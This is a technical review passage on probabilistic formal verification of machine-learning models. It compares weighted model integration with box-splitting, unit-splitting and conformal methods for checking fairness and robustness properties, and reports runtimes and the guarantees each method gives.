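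Noise tests carry some information about attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared the errors that random noise produced in image classifiers with the nearest errors that a deliberate search could find. In one measurement, about 40% of test images were misclassified under noise at least one time in a thousand. A nonzero error rate proves that there are errors for an attacker to find. A rate of exactly zero rules out errors only within the range of the noise distribution, and even there errors could remain at isolated points with probability zero.

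Zhao lists several measures between the average and the worst case that are based on the bad tail of the distribution, such as the average over the worst outcomes. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) treats the distribution of disturbances as unknown and aims for a conservative estimate of risk. This would suit a verifier who can put a limit on the size of the noise but doesn't know its distribution.

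### The case for use in regulation

Morettin's motive is to help enforce AI regulation. On his project page, *Probabilistic formal verification of AI/ML systems*, he argues that regulators have begun to build legal frameworks for AI, but the computational techniques to enforce them are still at an early stage. His example is a bank that must show that its lending model does not discriminate, given a model of the population. Group fairness is the natural place to start because its legal and mathematical criteria are already similar. According to *Quantifying Program Bias*, a recommendation by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission inspired the ratio of selection rates that FairSquare checks.

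Morettin and colleagues base their argument for one general method on the history of hardware and software verification. They attribute much of that field's success to algorithms that work for any property and any system written in a shared formal language. A regulator with such a tool could add a requirement without commissioning a new verifier. Conventional verification already relies heavily on satisfiability modulo theories, so one formula could include both a learned component and the ordinary software around it.

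The last point answers part of an objection from Zhao, who argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that a figure for the model alone can mislead. Engineers usually state reliability as failures per hour or per demand. A gate that decides correctly with probability 0.9999 makes a wrong decision every ten days on average if it handles 1,000 people a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next, for example whether a guard is watching, so the threshold k has to come from an analysis of the whole site.

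The European Union funded this work through a Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowship for Morettin at Trento. The project is called "Probabilistic Formal Verification for Provably Trustworthy AI" (PFV-4-PTAI). According to CORDIS, certification against fairness and safety requirements is pivotal for regulating AI, and the project's ultimate goal is to integrate the framework into existing probabilistic verification tools. Morettin also hopes to develop new kinds of model that are easier to verify. CORDIS lists two outputs, a data management plan and a paper presenting a benchmark suite for neuro-symbolic models. It omits the October 2024 paper on verification, which also acknowledges the grant.

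## How large a model can be verified, and how do newer methods compare?

The income classifier had three inputs and 16 hidden units. The largest network that Morettin and colleagues verified also had three inputs, but 96 hidden units, and the hardest checks on it took more than an hour each. Two separate factors limit the method to networks of about this size.

### Counting regions and integrating over them

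The first difficulty is the number of polytopes. Listing them exactly is at least as hard as model counting (#SAT). Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so 96 units have 2⁹⁶ on-off patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸. With few inputs, most of these patterns are impossible. Each unit in the first layer cuts the input space along a plane, so 32 units divide a three-dimensional space into at most 5,489 pieces. With ten inputs, they can produce about 108 million. Later layers and the boxes of a tree-shaped prior cut the pieces further.

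The second source of computation time is the integral over each polytope, which is at least as hard to compute as the polytope's volume. Morettin and colleagues note that computing a volume is NP-hard, whether exactly or approximately with a guaranteed error. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of dimensions, which explains why WMI-PA was slow on the longest motorway routes even though it computed only a few integrals.

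Hardness results of this kind compare the difficulty of problems, but they don't prove that running time has to grow exponentially. They also concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify. Still, verification problems fall outside the restricted classes for which researchers know fast WMI algorithms. The prototype verifier of October 2024 addresses only the first difficulty. Its designers kept the number of inputs at three so that each integral would take little computation.

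### How the prototype saves work

Bound propagation removes conditions before the search begins. The earlier one-unit network computes ReLU(2x − 1) and accepts results above 0.2. If the precondition limits the score x to between 0.7 and 0.9, then 2x − 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The unit is always on, so y = 2x − 1 can replace the if-then-else term, and the decision is always "accept". If x runs from 0.45 to 0.65 instead, 2x − 1 runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The unit can then be on or off, and the solver has to consider both cases.

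Neural network verifiers commonly use this technique. Morettin and colleagues extend it to any if-then-else whose condition describes a convex region, because the solver can then easily check the condition against the known ranges. This covers the conditions in graphical models and the splits in decision trees, including splits that combine several features. When the precondition is a neighbourhood around one input, the neighbourhood directly gives the starting ranges. For other preconditions, an optimiser can find the smallest and largest value of each variable.

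The verifier then works in four steps:

1. It encodes the property, the prior and the model, leaving out conditions that bound propagation has settled.
2. It computes Z, the probability of the precondition.
3. It picks four conditions inside the model and fixes their truth values in every combination, which divides the problem into up to 16 parts.
4. It solves the parts one by one and adds up the results. As soon as the total exceeds k·Z, it stops and answers "yes". If it finishes every part without passing k·Z, it answers "no".

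The verifier picks the four conditions by drawing random samples and estimating how often each condition is true among inputs that satisfy both the precondition and the postcondition. It prefers conditions that are true about half the time, since these divide the work most evenly. An unrepresentative sample can slow verification but doesn't affect the answer, because the integration is still exact.

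Stopping early saves work only when the probability being computed reaches the threshold. For local robustness, the prototype therefore checks whether the prediction changes with probability above 0.1, rather than whether it stays the same with probability at least 0.9. Most test points are fully robust, so the solver finds no region where the prediction changes and has nothing to integrate. Checking that the prediction stays the same would require it to integrate over 90% of the neighbourhood before stopping. On a non-robust point, the solver can stop once it has found that the prediction changes in just over 10% of the neighbourhood.

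Points where the prediction changes with a probability between 0 and 0.1 benefit least, because the solver must finish all the parts. A verifier that also tracked an upper bound could stop sooner on these points, but the prototype tracks only a lower bound.

### What the tests measured

The test data had three independent, normally distributed inputs and labels computed by a fixed formula. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units and classified every test input correctly. The random forest had 20 trees and an accuracy of 0.85. For each model, Morettin and colleagues checked the neighbourhoods of 100 test points, using a density estimation tree as the prior. The table gives mean times in seconds, without and with bound propagation (BP).

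| Radius | Network, no BP | Network, BP | Forest, no BP | Forest, BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 10.3 | 31.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 275.6 | 71.4 | 229.9 | 1.35 |

As the neighbourhood grows, the benefit shrinks from a factor of 23 to a factor of 4 for the network but rises from a factor of 5 to a factor of 170 for the forest. A likely reason is that each split in these trees compares one feature with a constant, so a range for that feature is often enough to determine the split's outcome. In a network, the ranges become looser with every layer.

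Verification times varied widely around the means. At radius 0.1, the network verifier took an average of 16 seconds per point for the 87 fully robust points and 624 seconds per point for the eight non-robust ones.

Dividing the problem into parts helped most with these hard cases. At radius 0.2, the average time for non-robust network cases fell from 5,067 seconds to 3,651 with the parts in random order, and to 2,744 with the sampling heuristic. The fully robust cases still took about 100 seconds. Across all 100 points, the heuristic cut the average time from about 940 seconds to 625.

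The heuristic often slowed verification on forests. At radius 0.1, it raised the time for the intermediate cases from 3.3 to 36.8 seconds. The increase was close to 35 seconds at all three radii tested, which suggests that the sampling takes a roughly fixed amount of time and saves time overall only when the search would otherwise be long.

The last test checked whether the network was equivalent to a smaller forest of eight trees. At radius 0.1, the two models agreed everywhere around 78 of the 100 points. They disagreed with probability below 0.1 around ten points and above 0.1 around the other 12. Those 12 took an average of 4,981 seconds each, or about 3,000 when the problem was divided into parts. A verifier built for only one kind of model could not make this comparison, but the generality takes more computing time. Without division, checking the pair took about 770 seconds per point,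 compared with 71 for the network alone.

Boetius and colleagues criticised the first version of the WMI proposal for providing neither code nor runtimes. The October 2024 version includes runtimes but is inconsistent about the code. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani promise the source "upon acceptance" in a footnote, but announce the release of the solver and benchmarks in the conclusion.

### Why not just sample?

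There is a much simpler way to estimate a probability: draw random inputs, run the model on each and count. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the observed share in n independent samples, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

An error of at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence means ε = 0.01 and a right-hand side of 0.001, which gives n = ln(2000)/0.0002, or about 38,005 samples. This number is the same for any kind of model, however many units or inputs it has, though each run takes longer on a larger model.

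This objection is hard to answer for the prototype's own tests. Running a 96-unit network 38,005 times takes a fraction of a second. The results would be enough to classify nearly every test point correctly as above or below the 0.1 threshold, leaving doubt only about those within 0.01 of it. The prior was itself a tree learned from samples, so it could easily be wrong by more than 0.01.

Exact integration has a clearer advantage when failures are very rare. If n samples contain no failure, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6.9/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 6.9 million samples, and one in a billion takes 6.9 billion. No number of samples proves that the rate is zero. Rare preconditions also increase the number of samples needed. If only one input in 10,000 satisfies the precondition and such inputs can't be drawn directly, collecting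 38,005 of them takes about 380 million draws. Certainty also matters when running many checks, since a thousand checks at 99.9% confidence can produce one wrong interval on average.

This extra precision is wasted on a population model learned from 10,000 people, because a small error in the prior can exceed a low failure rate. It is useful when a technical standard specifies the noise distribution, or when the prior is uniform over an approved operating range, because the distribution is then part of the requirement and not an estimate.

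### Dividing the input space into boxes

For most requirements, it is enough to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Boetius and colleagues use this to avoid difficult integrals. Like FairSquare, their verifier adds up the probabilities of boxes to get a lower and an upper bound. It checks each box with bound propagation, which takes much less computation than the SMT solving FairSquare uses to refine its boxes. It then splits undecided boxes further, starting with the most probable.

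The prior must have a formula for the probability of any box. Mixtures and Bayesian networks of simple distributions qualify, and a density estimation tree should too, because it is a mixture of uniform distributions over boxes. Correlated Gaussian inputs need one extra linear layer in front of the network.

Bounding the rate of violations can take much less time than computing it exactly. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between crewless aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. For one of them, an older exact method took 8 hours and 46 minutes to find that 1.43% of inputs violate a safety property. After ten seconds, the box method bounded the rate between 0.17% and 2.92%, which would be enough to verify a requirement that it be below 3%. After an hour, the bounds were 1.12% and 1.75%.

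The number of inputs limits Boetius and colleagues' method more than the size of the network. In a fairness test on US census data, the verifier handled seven inputs in under 30 minutes but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight. With four inputs, network size had little effect, even at 10,000 units. This may overstate how well the method scales, because the larger networks were no more accurate on this simple task and may have learned equally simple decision boundaries. The bounds are certain in exact arithmetic, but the paper leaves rounding errors to future work.

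Placing the boxes more cleverly helps. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, then fit a regression tree whose leaves become the new boxes. They still use bound propagation to check whether each box is safe, so the final range is guaranteed. The method requires Gaussian inputs but works with activation functions other than ReLU.

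On nine ACAS Xu networks, it took between 47 and 386 seconds and left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. A basic version of Boetius and colleagues' method ran out of time after two hours on all nine. But that version always split the longest side of a box, and Boetius and colleagues had found that a different rule worked better.

Li and colleagues also tested controllers for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and 100 hidden units. The runs took only 13 to 34 seconds on parallel hardware, but one ended with 65% of the probability still undecided. The researchers acknowledge that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case. Halving a box along each of nine inputs produces 512 smaller boxes, and doing the same for a small greyscale image with 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴.

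### Splitting on units, and accepting a margin of doubt

Image classifiers need a different kind of division. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the network's ReLU units, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Each split makes one unit linear, which tightens the bounds on the output. Boetius and colleagues had considered this promising but difficult, because the resulting regions are no longer boxes and integrating over them takes a lot of computation, as it does in WMI.

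Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method always reaches a correct answer for ReLU networks if it can compute these probabilities exactly. In their experiments, they estimated the probabilities by Monte Carlo sampling, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. Spallitta and colleagues also replaced the exact integrator in their WMI solver with an approximate one.

This trade-off makes it possible to verify much larger networks. For handwritten digits with small Gaussian noise, the better of two unit-splitting strategies settled every case for a network with six hidden layers of 256 units, in 6.2 seconds on average. The box method settled 23% within the two-minute limit. With ten layers of 1,024 units, unit splitting settled 57% and the box method 7%. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, the box method did better, settling 92% of cases compared with 48% for unit splitting. The number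 of inputs is therefore a better guide to which method to use than the number of units.

Object detectors are larger still. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification toolbox with a mode that uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that sets a safety margin from observed errors. This mode trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures the simpler model's errors on 9,230 fresh samples, and widens that model's predicted set of outputs to allow for them. If the widened set contains no unsafe outputs, the property passes. Checking three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, took between 111 and 132 seconds each.

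The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence, a new input from the sampling distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. A pass therefore doesn't rule out counterexamples. Testing 6,905 sampled inputs without finding a violation would support the same limit on the violation rate. Unlike that test, the toolbox also produces a set of possible outputs that it can pass to further stages of analysis.

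Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use samples to narrow the estimated ranges of hidden units, which helps a conventional verifier prove robustness. Their 99% figure is the confidence that a "robust" verdict is sound, whereas a WMI result of 0.99 means that the property holds for 99% of the probability in the prior.

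The next table compares the methods. The times come from different machines and questions, so they indicate scale but can't be used to rank the tools.

| Method | Largest tests | Prior | Properties | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMI prototype | 3 inputs, 96 units; 20-tree forest | Any that WMI can encode | Any in linear arithmetic, including comparisons between kinds of model | Exact | 71 s per point for the network at radius 0.1 |
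| Adaptive boxes | 5 inputs, 300 units; 7 inputs, 10 units | Any with a formula for box probabilities | Conditions on a network's probabilities, including parity ratios | Certain bounds | Under 30 min with 7 inputs |
| Probabilistic hulls | 9 inputs, 100 units; 5 inputs, 300 units | Gaussian | Linear conditions on outputs | Certain bounds, sometimes wide | 13–386 s |
| BaB-prob | 3,072 inputs, image networks | General in theory, Gaussian in tests | One linear condition on the output | Certain in theory, statistical in tests | 120 s limit |
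| NNV3, conformal mode | TinyYOLO | Any that the tool can sample | Conditions on outputs | 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence | 111–132 s |

WMI still covers the widest range of models and properties. The faster tools in the table verify neural networks, and none of their published tests compares a network with a forest. For checking only a fairness ratio on a small network, the box method is more practical and already gives an answer that is certain.

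### Faster integrals and built-in constraints

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) presents GASP!, an exact integrator that uses graphics processors to speed up integration in WMI. It cuts each polytope into simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, and evaluates the polynomial at selected points in each. A weighted sum of those values gives the exact integral, and the processor can handle many simplices and points at once. SAE4WMI still finds the polytopes, so GASP! does not reduce their number. Integration remains tractable if the number of dimensions is fixed, but adding dimensions still takes a lot more computation.

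GASP! can also reuse integrals it has already computed. The integral of a polynomial is a weighted sum of the integrals of its terms, such as x²y, and those integrals stay the same when only the coefficients change. A verifier could therefore check one model against several populations without recomputing them, provided that the priors have the same pieces and differ only in their coefficients.

Kurscheidt and colleagues developed the integrator for a different purpose, which was to build constraints into a model so that it cannot violate them. They add a layer to the end of a neural network, and the network supplies the coefficients of a polynomial density over the possible outputs. The layer sets the density to zero wherever an output would break the constraint, then divides by the remaining total, which is a weighted model integral, so that the probabilities add up to one. In their example,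 a model that predicts movement across a map gives zero probability to positions inside buildings and other obstacles. Because the constraint is the same for every input, the computationally demanding part of the integration happens only once, before training.

This removes the need to verify that constraint afterwards, but it works only for rules about outputs that the developer can write down in advance. Group fairness depends on the population, and robustness depends on how outputs change between nearby inputs, so a model with such a layer would still need a separate check for each.
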